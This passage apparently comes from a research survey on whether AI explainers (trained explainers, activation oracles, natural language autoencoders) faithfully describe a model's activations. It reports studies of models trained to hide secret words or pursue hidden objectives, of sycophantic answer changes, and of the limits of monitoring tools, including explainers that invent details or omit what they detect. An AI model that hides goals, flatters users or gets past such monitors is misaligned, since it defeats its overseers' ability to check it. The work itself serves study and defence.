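The explainer is also a changed copy of the target, not the target itself. Li and colleagues argue that explaining the models people already have is more useful than keeping the explainer and target identical. They suggest that later work could keep the two identical throughout training, so that the model always learns to describe its current self. In one version of the experiment, they used LoRA, a fine-tuning method that keeps the original weights and trains only a small addition to them. This copy had a simulation score of 45.6 on SAE features, compared with 45.1 for the fully retrained one, so the explainer apparently doesn't need extensive changes.

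Li and colleagues present trained explanations as a scalable complement to existing interpretability methods. Their approach also depends on those methods, because the training answers come from outside procedures such as labelling and patching. A trained explainer can quickly describe many more units, but it will probably reproduce any systematic error in those procedures.

### Leaving the network unchanged

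Pepper and colleagues avoid the problem of the changed copy by freezing the network. They train only the adapter described earlier, which turns a feature's direction h into αh + b before it enters the prompt. During training, the gradient of the loss passes back through the whole frozen network, but only the number α and the vector b change. For Llama 3.1 8B, that means adjusting 4,097 numbers, compared with 8 billion when retraining the full model. In a summary for general readers, they stress that the model interprets its own activations.

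This small adapter can't store the label of any particular feature, because it multiplies every direction by the same number and adds the same offset. Everything specific in an answer has to come from the feature's direction and from what the frozen network does with it.

Larger adapters lack this safeguard. When Pepper and colleagues let the adapter transform the direction with a full matrix of about 16.8 million numbers, its error fell to 0.64 on the training labels but was 1.74 on new ones. They compare this adapter to a lookup table. The simplest adapter had an error of 1.79 on new labels and almost the same error on its training labels. Adding a small matrix term to the simplest adapter lowered the error on new labels to 1.62.

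Freezing the network also seems to reduce accuracy only slightly. A frozen network with an adapter was tested on features from an SAE that the company Goodfire made for the 8B model, and the test texts for its descriptions activated the feature 59.2 per cent of the time. The figure was 62.3 per cent for a network fine-tuned with LoRA on the same data.

Pepper and colleagues claim that an adapter can outperform the labels on which it trains. They report in their abstract that, for Llama 3.3 70B, texts written from the adapter's descriptions activated the feature 71 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for the training labels. The 63 per cent is generous to the labels, because it comes from choosing the best of six candidates, the original label and five paraphrases. The adapter also had six attempts, at different scales.

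Choosing the best of several noisy results inflates the score. Suppose six descriptions each activate a feature half the time, and researchers test each with ten texts. The best of the six will typically get about seven hits out of ten, even though all six are equally good. In a revised analysis, Pepper and colleagues picked the best candidate in one round and measured it again in another. The adapter then scored 69.7 per cent, the labels with paraphrases 60.4 per cent and the labels alone 50.0 per cent.

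The adapter therefore kept its lead at this size, but it doesn't lead in every model. For Gemma-2-9B, the best adapter and the labels with paraphrases scored about the same, at 38.9 and 39.1 per cent respectively.

An explainer can do better than the labels it was trained on. Pepper and colleagues compare this to fitting a line through scattered data points, where the line can be closer to the truth than most of the points. Each label contains its own errors, and an adapter this simple can only learn what the labels have in common. One label, about completing a code snippet, was shared by 51 features, so it provided little information about any of them.

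The best description also depends on the test. Pepper and colleagues used a second test in which a judge reads a description and picks out the texts that activate the feature. For one feature, "Technical explanations of how software systems work" scored 0.80 out of 1 on this test, but none of the texts written from it activated the feature. A description that mentioned embedded and operating systems scored 0 with the judge, but every text written from it activated the feature. Pepper and colleagues chose this example because the two tests disagreed so strongly. They suggest that the broad description covers the feature's weaker triggers, while the narrow one names what activates it most reliably. Both descriptions cover what activates the feature, and neither test measures the feature's effect.

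Pepper and colleagues credit the offset b with 85 per cent of the improvement, but that figure is based on the error in predicting the wording of labels, not on whether the labels are accurate. The adapter they trained on labels in capital letters helps to separate the two. When they scaled its input down so far that the offset dominated, every answer was in capitals, but only 12.6 per cent of the test texts activated the feature. At about four times that scale, 80 per cent of the answers were still in capitals, and 42.8 per cent of the texts activated the feature. So the offset mostly supplies the form of the answer, and the answer becomes accurate only when the feature's direction has enough influence.

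The adapters remove the objection about the changed copy, but they don't settle whether a network has privileged access to its own units. Pepper and colleagues argue that freezing the network is the safest way to preserve such access if it exists, but they compare their adapters with labels and other methods on the same model, not with a different model. Some of their results also fit the explanation based on similarity. The instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B could describe a set of features from SAEs that another group had trained on the base version, because the two models share most of their directions.

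## Does the account come from the unit or from what the explainer already knows?

An explainer is a capable language model that usually shares much of the target's general knowledge. When Ghandeharioun and colleagues had a network describe Princess Diana from one activation, the activation may have identified only the person, and the network may have supplied the details from what it already knew. A true description therefore doesn't show whether its details came from the activation or from the network's own knowledge.

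The experiments on this question use whole activations, often from many token positions at once, rather than single units, so they can't show how often explainers make things up about a unit. They do show how a fluent explainer responds when asked for more information than the vector contains, which can happen just as easily with a single direction.

### Questions that text alone can answer

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Millicent Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026; not the Li of the previous section) tested two ways of reading activations. Patchscopes inserts an activation into a network that has not been fine-tuned for the task. LatentQA, by Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, uses a language model fine-tuned to answer questions about inserted activations. Earlier evaluations of both methods had used six kinds of fact, such as a country's currency or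 an athlete's sport.

As a control, Millicent Li's team gave the same language model the original text and the question, but no activations. The table shows the average share of correct answers.

| Model | Text only | LatentQA | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 64% | 38% |
| Ministral 8B | 68% | 61% | 27% |

LatentQA did beat the text-only control on some tasks. With Llama, for example, it identified the right sport for 84 per cent of athletes, compared with 76 per cent from text alone. But with Ministral, the control did better on that task. The Patchscopes figures are unstable. Llama's average rose to 49 per cent when the researchers reran the test with the work split differently across processors.

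These results show that good scores on these questions are not evidence that an explainer read anything beyond the text. They don't prove that the explainers ignored the activations, which had little to add because the text-only model had the same knowledge as the target.

An explainer can get such scores through text inversion, recovering the input text from the activations and answering from that text. To test whether this was possible, Millicent Li and colleagues trained separate models on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct text from activations in Llama's layer 15. Given the activations at all token positions, the models reproduced the text almost word for word. Given a single activation, the better of two models kept the structure but changed the names, turning "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" into "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005".

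An ordinary Llama then answered the questions from the rebuilt texts. With texts rebuilt from all positions, it averaged 64 per cent, the same as LatentQA. With texts rebuilt from one activation, it averaged about 30 per cent, compared with 38 per cent for Patchscopes. However, Patchscopes made one attempt for each layer where the activation could be inserted, and got credit if any attempt contained the answer. With a single attempt at layer 15, it scored no higher than 16 per cent on any task.

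### When the target and the explainer know different things

To tell whether an answer comes from the target or from the explainer's own training, researchers need a target that has learned something the explainer hasn't. Millicent Li and colleagues invented 72 people and gave each a country and a favourite food, drink, sport, kind of music and board game. Language models wrote 500 biographies and interviews about each person, and the researchers fine-tuned the target, but not the explainer, on these texts. The target then processed "My name is" followed by one of the names, and the explainer had to supply the person's attributes from the target's activations.

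The data came in three versions. In the first, the attributes suit the name, so Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes cricket. In the shuffled version, he comes from France and likes skiing. In the fantasy version, the names are invented, and Gravos Brixuna comes from Veloria and plays Zephyrball. The table shows how often each method gave the country that the target had learned, with Llama as both target and explainer.

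| What the target learned | Text only | Patchscopes | LatentQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes that suit the name | 36% | 17% | 72% |
| Shuffled attributes | 2% | 9% | 3% |
| Fantasy attributes | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The shuffled version shows that LatentQA did not read the target's knowledge, although the first row alone would suggest that it did. In that version, 94 per cent of LatentQA's answers matched the original countries. For example, the target had learned that Mohammad Aziz was French, but the explainer answered with the country that his name suggests.

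Patchscopes scored higher on shuffled sports and board games, at 24 and 27 per cent, but most of that success was probably luck, because a text-only model scored 19 per cent on both when the researchers gave it the same number of attempts.

The zeros in the fantasy version are harder to interpret, because the target's activations may have contained little for any explainer to find. The target had learned many of the facts. When asked directly, it got the country right 86 per cent of the time and the board game 50 per cent. But it may not have had those facts in its activations while reading "My name is Gravos Brixuna". In a larger fantasy dataset with at most ten possible answers per attribute, a simple classifier trained on the target's activations was right only 18 to 38 per cent of the time. The explainer would also have had to spell out a word it had never seen.

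A reversed experiment avoids this difficulty. The researchers taught the fantasy facts to the explainer but not to the target. A faithful explainer should have scored zero, since the target had not learned the facts. LatentQA averaged 27 per cent and Patchscopes 37 per cent. When both models had learned the facts, the averages were 24 and 35 per cent. The comparison is rough, because in that test the explainer had not seen the particular people before. Still, the scores show no sign that the target's knowledge mattered. The explainer apparently used the activations to identify the person, then recalled the facts it had been taught.

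### Activation oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extended LatentQA with a much broader mix of training. An activation oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the target that answers questions about the target's activations. It learns from about a million examples of three kinds:

- questions about the instructions a model received before a conversation, such as an instruction to act like a pirate
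- yes-or-no questions from seven classification datasets, such as whether a review is positive
- passages for which the oracle must predict up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the activations it receives.

The prompt to the oracle gives the number of the layer, a row of question marks as placeholders, and then the question. After an early layer, the program adds one activation vector v to the vector h at each placeholder:

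new h = h + |h| · v / |v|

Here |h| and |v| are the lengths of the vectors. If h has length 10 and v has length 200, v is scaled down to length 10 before it is added. Every vector is therefore added at the same strength relative to h, which removes the search for a suitable scale that the untrained method requires. An oracle can also receive an SAE feature's direction this way. Karvonen and colleagues tried including SAE feature interpretation in the training but left it out because the results were mixed.

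The best evidence for oracles comes from a version of the game Taboo. Other researchers had fine-tuned 20 copies of Gemma-2-9B, each to give hints about a secret word without stating it. The word didn't appear in the prompt, and the oracle had trained only on activations from the original Gemma. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier interpretability method. In another test, the target received a secret instruction in coded form. The oracle identified it 59 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for the best earlier interpretability method.

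Text inversion can't explain the Taboo result, because the text doesn't contain the word, and the oracle's general knowledge can't reveal which word a particular copy is hiding. But an oracle could still get some words right by naming the same few likely ones for every model. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) checks a related kind of explainer for this error, using models that each have their own hidden word. False mentions were rare for most words, but "book" appeared in 40 per cent of the descriptions of Qwen2.5-7B models with a different hidden word, so a high score on the "book" model would mean little.

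*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a cleaner comparison, in which three copies of a model, each with a different secret word, processed the same text. The same explainer gave a different answer for each copy, so only the activations could have made the difference.

Karvonen and colleagues got a similar separation by subtracting activations. They ran an original model and a fine-tuned copy on the same prompt and gave the oracle the difference, which removes most of what both models took from the prompt. For a copy fine-tuned on risky financial advice, the oracle identified the financial theme even though the prompt was innocuous. An automated investigator using the oracle averaged 2 out of 5, the score for identifying the right subject. It did about as well when it used an older method instead.

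The oracle study's own version of the test with invented people also used shuffled attributes. Accuracy for the open models rose from about 5 per cent without training to about 14 per cent with the full training mix. Accuracy for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35 per cent, but the choice of training made no clear difference for that model. So oracles can read some knowledge that isn't in the text, but most of their answers on this test were wrong.

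Even an answer that depends on the activations may not describe what the target has computed. Anthropic's summary of the oracle research gives the example of a model that represents several clues about a user's background but not the conclusion that the user is Irish. An oracle trained to guess users' backgrounds could combine the clues and output "Irish", so the conclusion would come from the oracle rather than the target. Similarly, an explainer might find a neat category that covers everything a unit promotes but that the network never uses.

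Training can also make an explainer leave things out. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to play a game in which they hid one of five words, then trained oracles on the activations of these copies. They expected each oracle to specialise in its own target. On the copies that gave hints and had trained only on the game, the oracle for the original model named the hidden word 94 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent for oracles trained on copies with a different hidden word and only 35 per cent for those trained on a copy with the same word. A simple classifier could still detect the word inside these oracles, so they had the information but left it out of their answers. An omission from an explainer's account is therefore weak evidence that the unit lacks the omitted feature.

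### Vague answers, inventions and repairs

*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that oracles often gave answers too vague to be proved wrong, and confidently made up details when asked for specifics. It also attributes many apparent successes to text inversion, because most of an oracle's training is predicting nearby tokens.

The critics therefore set three tasks in which the nearby text didn't contain the answer, and the oracle performed at or near chance on all of them. In the first, it had to predict the result of an arithmetic problem before the target had written any of it. It kept giving the same few numbers, whatever the problem. In the second, the target had changed its answer to please the user and then justified the new answer without mentioning the user. The oracle couldn't reliably tell these justifications from honest ones. In the third,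 a logic puzzle lacked essential information, and the oracle couldn't identify what was confusing the target.

It did better at explaining why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning. But when the critics edited the earlier reasoning, they found that the correct answers mostly repeated keywords close to the point of the question. Oracles also detected weak steering before it showed in the target's text. This is closer to the case of a single unit, because steering adds one direction.

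In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) accept most of these complaints and trace some of them to the training questions. Many of the old questions were about details of a prompt that the activations may not have retained, so training rewarded guessing. For the new questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 splits a model's written reasoning in two and asks about the second part. The answer should be hard to infer from the text of the first part but plausibly present in its activations. Bauer and colleagues also train on text the target wrote itself, take activations from five neighbouring layers and insert them more strongly.

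They measured the results with AObench, a new set of tasks. On the overall scale, zero represents chance.

| Measure (higher is better) | Original recipe | Full new recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 0.244 | 0.435 |
| Avoiding invention | 68.8% | 84.6% |
| Being specific | 0.076 | 0.205 |

The new questions alone raised the overall score to 0.310, but Bauer and colleagues call the gains in capability marginal and say that the oracles still often make things up. Language models did much of the grading, and Bauer and colleagues found them unreliable judges of open-ended answers.

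Part of the original criticism also came from how the critics scored the answers. On a task about detecting flattery, the original oracle answered "no" to almost everything, so its accuracy was 50 per cent. But it had picked up a signal that these answers didn't show. Given one random case where the target was flattering the user and one where it was honest, the oracle gave "yes" a higher probability for the flattering case 83 per cent of the time.

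Oracles did much worse when they received fewer activations, which is less encouraging for explaining single units. When asked why a model was about to change course, the original oracle averaged 1.26 out of 5 with only the last activation and 2.10 with the last 50. Inventions became less frequent, roughly in proportion, as the researchers supplied activations from more positions. A unit's direction is a single vector and represents less than a normal activation does. The explainers from the previous section trained on single directions, so they may do better, but these results give no reason to expect an explainer to withhold an answer when it has little information.

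Repeating the question helps filter out some invented answers. In the Taboo task, single answers were right 46.6 per cent of the time. When Bauer and colleagues kept only cases in which at least eight out of ten answers agreed, 94.3 per cent were right, though this left fewer than a fifth of the cases. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) also found that agreement among twenty answers was the best guide to whether a free-text answer was right. But both studies used secret words, for which the oracle has no obvious default answer. Agreement would not protect against the error about Mohammad Aziz, because an explainer that relies on a stereotype will give the same wrong answer every time.

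Another fix is to show the recovered text. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026), one model rebuilds the text from an activation without seeing any question. A second model, which sees neither the activation nor the original text, answers the question from the rebuilt text. If it names the wrong host for an awards ceremony, a researcher can check whether the mistake was already in the rebuilt text.

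On questions about the topic and details of short texts, this method scored 0.608 out of 1, compared with 0.475 for LatentQA and 0.423 for an activation oracle. Its lead may be somewhat inflated, because the same model graded the answers and supplied the rewards in training. Before it was trained on those rewards, the method scored 0.458, slightly below LatentQA. Recovering a text is evidently a good way to answer questions about what it says. But the model that rebuilds the text can fill gaps with plausible names and dates, so the rebuilt text also needs checking.

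### What a control has to contain

The simplest control is to ask the explainer the same question with no activation, or with one from an unrelated text. This shows how often it answers correctly without the relevant activation, and would have exposed the repeated numbers and the overused "book". *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* recommends running the explainer without activations as a standard check.

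If the activation came from a text, researchers should also compare the explainer with a model that has the same training but receives the text instead. Bauer and colleagues briefly tried this and found that the text-trained model performed about as well as their oracle, though they mention the result only in a footnote and don't consider it strong evidence. If the result held up, an oracle could still reveal whether a particular activation contains some piece of information, but it would be no better than reading the text for monitoring a model.

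In one AObench test, the oracle receives activations from the same tokens in different contexts, and the test checks whether its answers change. If they do, the oracle is using more than those tokens. But a transformer's activations also carry information from earlier text, so the oracle could still be doing text inversion by recovering that earlier text from the activations.

The most informative control gives the target a fact that contradicts the explainer's likely guess and scores the answers against both the fact and the guess. The test with shuffled attributes did this, and it showed both that the answers were wrong and whose knowledge they reflected. A failure is easier to interpret if a simple classifier can find the fact in the activation, because the information was then available to the explainer.

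Inserting only an SAE feature's direction rules out text inversion, because there is no source text to recover, but the explainer can still rely on its own associations. Suppose a direction is close to the directions for "snow" and "ice", but the unit is active only on the names of ski resorts. An explainer could pick up the wintry theme and call it a unit for cold weather. That would be the same kind of error as assigning Mohammad Aziz to Pakistan, because the explainer gets partial information from the vector and fills in the rest with what usually goes with it.

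Testing random directions, like those in the blank-image experiment, would show how much of the description the explainer produces regardless of the unit. To test whether it relies on learned associations, researchers would need units whose roles differ from what their directions suggest. They could create one by retraining only the target's later layers, so that a direction that used to promote "snow" now promotes "sand". The direction stays the same, so a separate explainer would receive the same input as before and could not detect the change. If the retrained target explained the direction instead, the network producing the answer would at least contain the change.

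## Can rebuilding the activation from the words show that the words are true?

The trained explainers in the earlier sections learned from answers that researchers already had, such as feature labels or facts from a text. For most activations, nobody has an answer to train on. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) avoids the need for one by turning an activation into words and then turning the words back into an activation. If the rebuilt activation is close to the original, the words must have kept much of the information in it, but they may still be false.

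Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, tested natural language autoencoders (NLAs) on three of Anthropic's Claude models. An NLA describes the whole vector of activations at one layer and one token, not a single unit. But it offers a way to check a description without a label, and researchers could check descriptions of units in a similar way.

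### The round trip

An NLA consists of two modified copies of the target model. The verbaliser receives a fixed prompt that asks for an explanation, with an activation in place of one token's embedding, and writes a few short passages. The reconstructor has only the target's layers up to the one the activation came from. It receives the passages but not the original activation, and a learned formula converts its own activation at the last token into an estimate of the original.

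Training reduces the average squared distance between the two:

loss = average of |h − ĥ|²

Here h is the original activation, scaled to length 1, and ĥ is the reconstruction. Because the size of this loss means little by itself, researchers report the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

FVE = 1 − loss / average of |h − m|²

where m is the mean of all the activations. An FVE of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and an FVE of 0 means that the reconstructor did no better than always guessing the mean. Suppose there are only two activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their mean is (0.5, 0.5), and each lies at a squared distance of 0.5 from it. If the reconstructor guesses (0.8, 0.2) for the first and (0.2, 0.8) for the second, the loss is 0.08 and the FVE is 1 − 0.08/0.5 = 0.84.

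The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient descent. Gradients can't pass back through a choice of words, so the verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, which makes it more likely to write the kinds of description that led to good reconstructions.

A plain copy of the target wrote nonsense because it had never received a middle-layer activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore gave both copies a warm start. They cut texts off at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to list the four or five features that a language model would use to predict what comes next. The verbaliser learned to produce Claude's summary from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the summary. This gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Training on reconstruction, with a penalty that kept the verbaliser's writing close to its starting style, then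 raised the FVE to between 0.6 and 0.8.

The verbaliser first learns to imitate guesses that Claude made from the text without seeing any activation. Later training rewards only reconstruction. If the verbaliser wrote "cats" for every activation about cities and "dogs" for every activation about snow, the reconstructor could learn the code and rebuild both, although every description would be false. In some early runs without this warm start, the descriptions became garbled while the fraction of variance explained (FVE) went up.

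### What the descriptions get right

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the descriptions contained a private code by rewriting them before the reconstructor read them. Paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their passages or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop didn't grow over training. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, found much the same in a smaller, publicly released NLA. Having another model rewrite a description damaged the reconstruction only 2.1 per cent as much as replacing it with the description of a different activation. The reconstructor evidently responds to what the sentences mean rather than to hidden signals in their wording.

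The descriptions also agreed well with the SAE features active on the same activations. This agreement supports the descriptions' themes more than their details, because the descriptions were often more specific than the features.

Another check is whether the descriptions contain anything a reader couldn't get from the text. Scores improved during training on the five tasks that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used to track the NLAs, but they concede that a language model with the full text would probably do well on all five. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, chose harder questions. They asked Qwen3-8B for the age group of a blog's author, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. For almost all of 32 wordings of the question, Qwen answered more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the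 text itself. Text inversion can't fully account for this, since even a perfect copy of the text would have been less useful to Qwen than the descriptions. However, Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone, so the descriptions may add less for a more capable reader.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports a test on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to pursue a hidden objective. An automated investigator without access to the training data identified the objective 12 to 15 per cent of the time with an NLA, and less than 3 per cent of the time with other tools. The NLA's training texts didn't mention the objective, but both its parts began as copies of the model that had learned it. Some of the answers could therefore have come from the verbaliser's weights rather than the activation, like the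 invented facts that explainers produced in the experiments by Millicent Li's team.

*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* reports the results closest to the case of a single direction. The researchers added and subtracted the activations of single words, as in "king" − "man" + "woman", and gave the verbaliser the result. At the position of the word itself, 80 to 87 per cent of descriptions named the expected fourth word, here "queen", and almost none named the subtracted word. The verbaliser can thus describe a vector that no text produced. But each vector still combines three whole activations, and naming the right word doesn't show what the vector would do in the network.

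### Themes, details and false claims

The same descriptions contain many false claims. Given a text about Korean historical records, an NLA named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. In an example from Anthropic, the description of a short poem quotes the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which wasn't in the prompt.

In the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6, about 64 per cent of claims about a text's theme were true, compared with 28 per cent of those about named people or things and 24 per cent of those about details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the overall rate of false claims stayed roughly flat through training, while reconstruction kept improving. They advise reading the descriptions for themes and giving more weight to a claim that recurs at several neighbouring tokens, since such claims are more often true.

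They also tried using the reconstructor to detect false claims. They deleted one claim at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims did more damage on average than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the text did more damage than deleting unrelated ones. But individual results were too noisy to identify which claims were false. The test also covered only claims about the input text, which anyone can check by reading it, and not claims about what the model was doing, which matter most and are hardest to check.

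Šekrst and Geld argue that this pattern reflects how close a claim is to the right subject, not whether it is true. A false claim about a related subject moves the reconstruction to roughly the right region, so it gets some credit. In their example, a description claims that an activation occurs on apologetic words such as "sorry" and that it reflects a decision by the model to break bad news gently. The first claim may be enough to locate the activation, in which case the second could be missing or wrong without changing the score much.

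The problem would be worse for single units. An SAE has a fixed list of features, so a decoder that knew the list could rebuild any feature's direction perfectly from its number. The explanation "Feature 4,217" would get an FVE of 1 without describing the feature at all.

Denamganaï measured the gap between identifying an activation and describing it correctly. He passed competing descriptions through the reconstructor and recorded which result was closer to the real activation. The right description gave the closer result in all 320 comparisons with a description of a different conversation. When the alternative was the same description with one claim changed, for example from "trademark" to "copyright", the original gave the closer result only 60.2 per cent of the time. With 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 points, that is compatible with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

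This experiment may exaggerate the failure. Denamganaï assumed that the verbaliser's original description was true. If it was false, both versions were false and there was no right answer, which would pull the score towards 50 per cent. Given how many details NLAs get wrong, this probably happened in some of the 35 cases. The altered descriptions also shared at least 96 per cent of their words with the originals, so the reconstructor had little difference to detect, though many of the mistakes that would mislead a human reader are that small.

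### Starting from false descriptions

A replication on Qwen2.5-7B provides the most direct evidence that words can rebuild an activation without being true. The researchers used the code that Fraser-Taliente's team had released and changed only the summaries for the warm start. They asked Claude to identify which features of the text mattered and then write something related but false instead of stating them. For an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century. A control version started from ordinary summaries. Claude also judged the finished descriptions, counting a claim as plausible if it was true of the text.

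| | Ordinary start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE at the end of training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims at the end of training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The version with the false start almost caught up on reconstruction, but 99.3 per cent of its claims were still implausible. Someone who saw only the two final FVEs would not suspect that one version was about ten times as truthful as the other. The control is also worrying, because its FVE rose from 0.61 to 0.70 during training while its share of plausible claims fell by almost two thirds.

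Training did remove useless words. In another run, every summary ended with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage, and the verbaliser dropped it within the first 12 per cent of the reinforcement learning. The sentence was always the same, so it took up space without helping the reconstructor recover the activation. A false claim that varies with the activation can help the reconstructor, so training puts less pressure on the verbaliser to drop it.

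The replication covered one fairly small and dated model and used a fifth as many documents as the original recipe for that model. Even its control was much less truthful than the NLA for Opus 4.6, though different judges scored the two. A larger model might recover better from a bad start. However, the Opus NLA's FVE was 0.61, lower than that of either Qwen version, so its greater truthfulness didn't come from better reconstruction.

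One explanation is that reconstruction depends mostly on a few true words. Even when Claude made up everything else, it nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly, and the activation at a token depends heavily on that token. *some observations about nla explanations* reports that descriptions from an NLA for Gemma 3 12B usually have three paragraphs, the last of them about the final token. Removing that paragraph damaged reconstruction far more than removing the other two together. The Qwen researchers also trained a version on only the last paragraph of Claude's summaries, and it reached an FVE of 0.67. Bazzani and Mossing gave a reconstructor for Qwen3-8B only the last 12 tokens of the text, with no description, and it reached 0.64. However, *NLA Thought Anchors* found that the first sentence of a description mattered most, so the pattern may depend on the model or the kind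 of activation.

The other explanation is that the false claims follow a pattern. If Claude tends to write "Portugal" when the text is about Latin America, a reconstructor trained on these summaries can learn to treat "Portugal" as a sign of Latin America. The paraphrase tests would not detect this, because a good paraphrase keeps the false claim and the reconstructor can still decode it. Those tests show that the information is in the meaning of the sentences, but not that the reconstructor interprets that meaning literally.

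Both explanations could be partly right. Removing the final paragraph from the false descriptions would help separate them. If reconstruction then got much worse, it had depended on the true last word, but if it stayed about as accurate, the false claims contained real information.

In either case, a high FVE shows that the words carry information to a decoder trained on words of that kind. A human reader without that training will take the words in their ordinary sense.

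### Rewarding truth directly

Bazzani and Mossing added a reward for accuracy. For the last 50 steps of training, a language model compared each description with the text and with several possible continuations, rewarding specific claims that were correct and penalising false ones. This made the checkable claims substantially more accurate. When they used the reward throughout training, the verbaliser learned to avoid errors by being vague. One description mentioned only an "academic event or presentation announcement involving Korean language or cultural participation".

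The extra reward needs an outside judge who can check the claims, so it helps only where the truth is already available. Claims about the model's inner state were neither rewarded nor penalised. Training might make the verbaliser more careful about those claims too, but the experiment doesn't show that it did.

Bazzani and Mossing also found that more training on reconstruction can make descriptions less useful. They had Qwen answer mathematics problems without writing out its working, and checked whether the descriptions mentioned a plausible method. Scores rose during the first 100 training steps and then declined, although reconstruction was still improving. They suggest that the verbaliser has limited space and uses it for whatever helps reconstruction most. The calculation method may be important to someone auditing the model but make up only a small part of the activation.

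Karvonen and colleagues report a discouraging result about the effects of an activation. Several ways of reading activations, including NLAs, were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether a change to the prompt would change the model's behaviour.

### Editing the words and steering with the difference

The reconstructor also makes it possible to test a description by intervention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The description of the activation at the end of the line mentioned a rabbit several times, which suggested that the model had already chosen "rabbit" as its rhyme. They rewrote the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They then passed both versions through the reconstructor and took the difference between the results:

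Δ = (reconstruction from edited text) − (reconstruction from original text)

Subtracting removes most of what the two descriptions share, including errors that are the same in both. They added Δ to the model's real activation at the end of the line:

new h = h + α · |h| · Δ / |Δ|

Here α sets the steering strength, so an α of 0.5 adds a vector half as long as the activation. At that strength and above, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering worked only about half the time, and some endings were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

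This is better evidence than a good reconstruction, because the description led to a prediction about the model's behaviour that could have failed. But the edited text contained the word "mouse", so Δ may have made that word more likely whether or not the model had been planning a rhyme. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge this. They also replaced the activation outright with the one rebuilt from the edited text. This had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it consistently produced "mouse" in Haiku 3.5, at a layer where earlier work had located the planning.

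Their second edit avoided naming the expected answer. They asked Opus for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model usually gave an even number without mentioning the reward. At one token in the system prompt, they changed "reward" to "penalty" in five descriptions and steered with the average difference. This produced odd answers more often than steering with a random vector of the same kind. Nothing in the edit directly promotes odd numbers, so the model must have used the changed information about the reward. However, the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and it apparently can't be reproduced through Anthropic's public service.

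Šekrst and Geld accept that the activation affects the choice of number but offer a weaker reading. The difference vector may carry the content of the edit into the model, which then responds as it would to a prompt saying that even numbers bring a penalty. On this reading, the experiment shows that the reconstructor can turn words into a vector with the right effect, but not that the original activation was a belief about rewards rather than a copy of the instructions or a tendency towards even numbers.

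The same objection applies to the rabbit example. Even if the verbaliser had invented the planned rhyme and the activation contained nothing about a rabbit, the two descriptions would still differ by "mouse" in place of "rabbit", and adding that difference might still produce "mouse". A useful control would be to apply the same vector at places where the description mentions no rhyme. If it worked equally well there, its success would be little evidence for the original description.

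Even a clean result would support only the edited claim. The description of the couplet's first line also contained the phrase about the white jacket, which the steering experiment didn't test. Šekrst and Geld therefore propose checking descriptions one clause at a time. If editing a clause doesn't change the reconstruction, the FVE doesn't support the clause, and researchers should mark it as unverified. If the reconstruction changes, they can steer with the difference and see whether the model behaves as expected if the clause is true.

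For a single unit, researchers can make this check without a reconstructor. They already have the unit's direction, so they can raise or lower its activation and compare the result with the description, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues did. Rebuilding the activation from the description adds little, since it would mainly show that the description picks out the right unit, and the researchers already know which unit they asked about.

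## Can a network report on a unit that is active inside it without being handed it?

The explainers discussed so far all received the unit's direction, or a whole activation, as part of their input. In strict self-report, the model receives no vector and must detect that a unit is active.

The worry that such reports are stories made up afterwards comes from research on people. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who had to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right. None gave its position as a reason, and nearly all denied that position could have affected them. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often can't observe the causes of their choices, and instead explain them using a theory of what would plausibly cause them. An outside observer with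 the same theory would give the same explanation.

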